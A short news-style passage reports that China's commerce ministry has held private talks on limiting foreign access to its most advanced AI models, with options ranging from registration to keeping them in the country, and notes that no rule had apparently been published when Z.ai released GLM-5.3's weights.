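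China may still impose the restriction that American officials cannot. Its commerce ministry has led private talks since June about limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*. The options ranged from simple registration for basic models to keeping the most capable ones inside China. Officials had not made a decision by late July and do not appear to have published a rule since. Z.ai was still free to release GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August.
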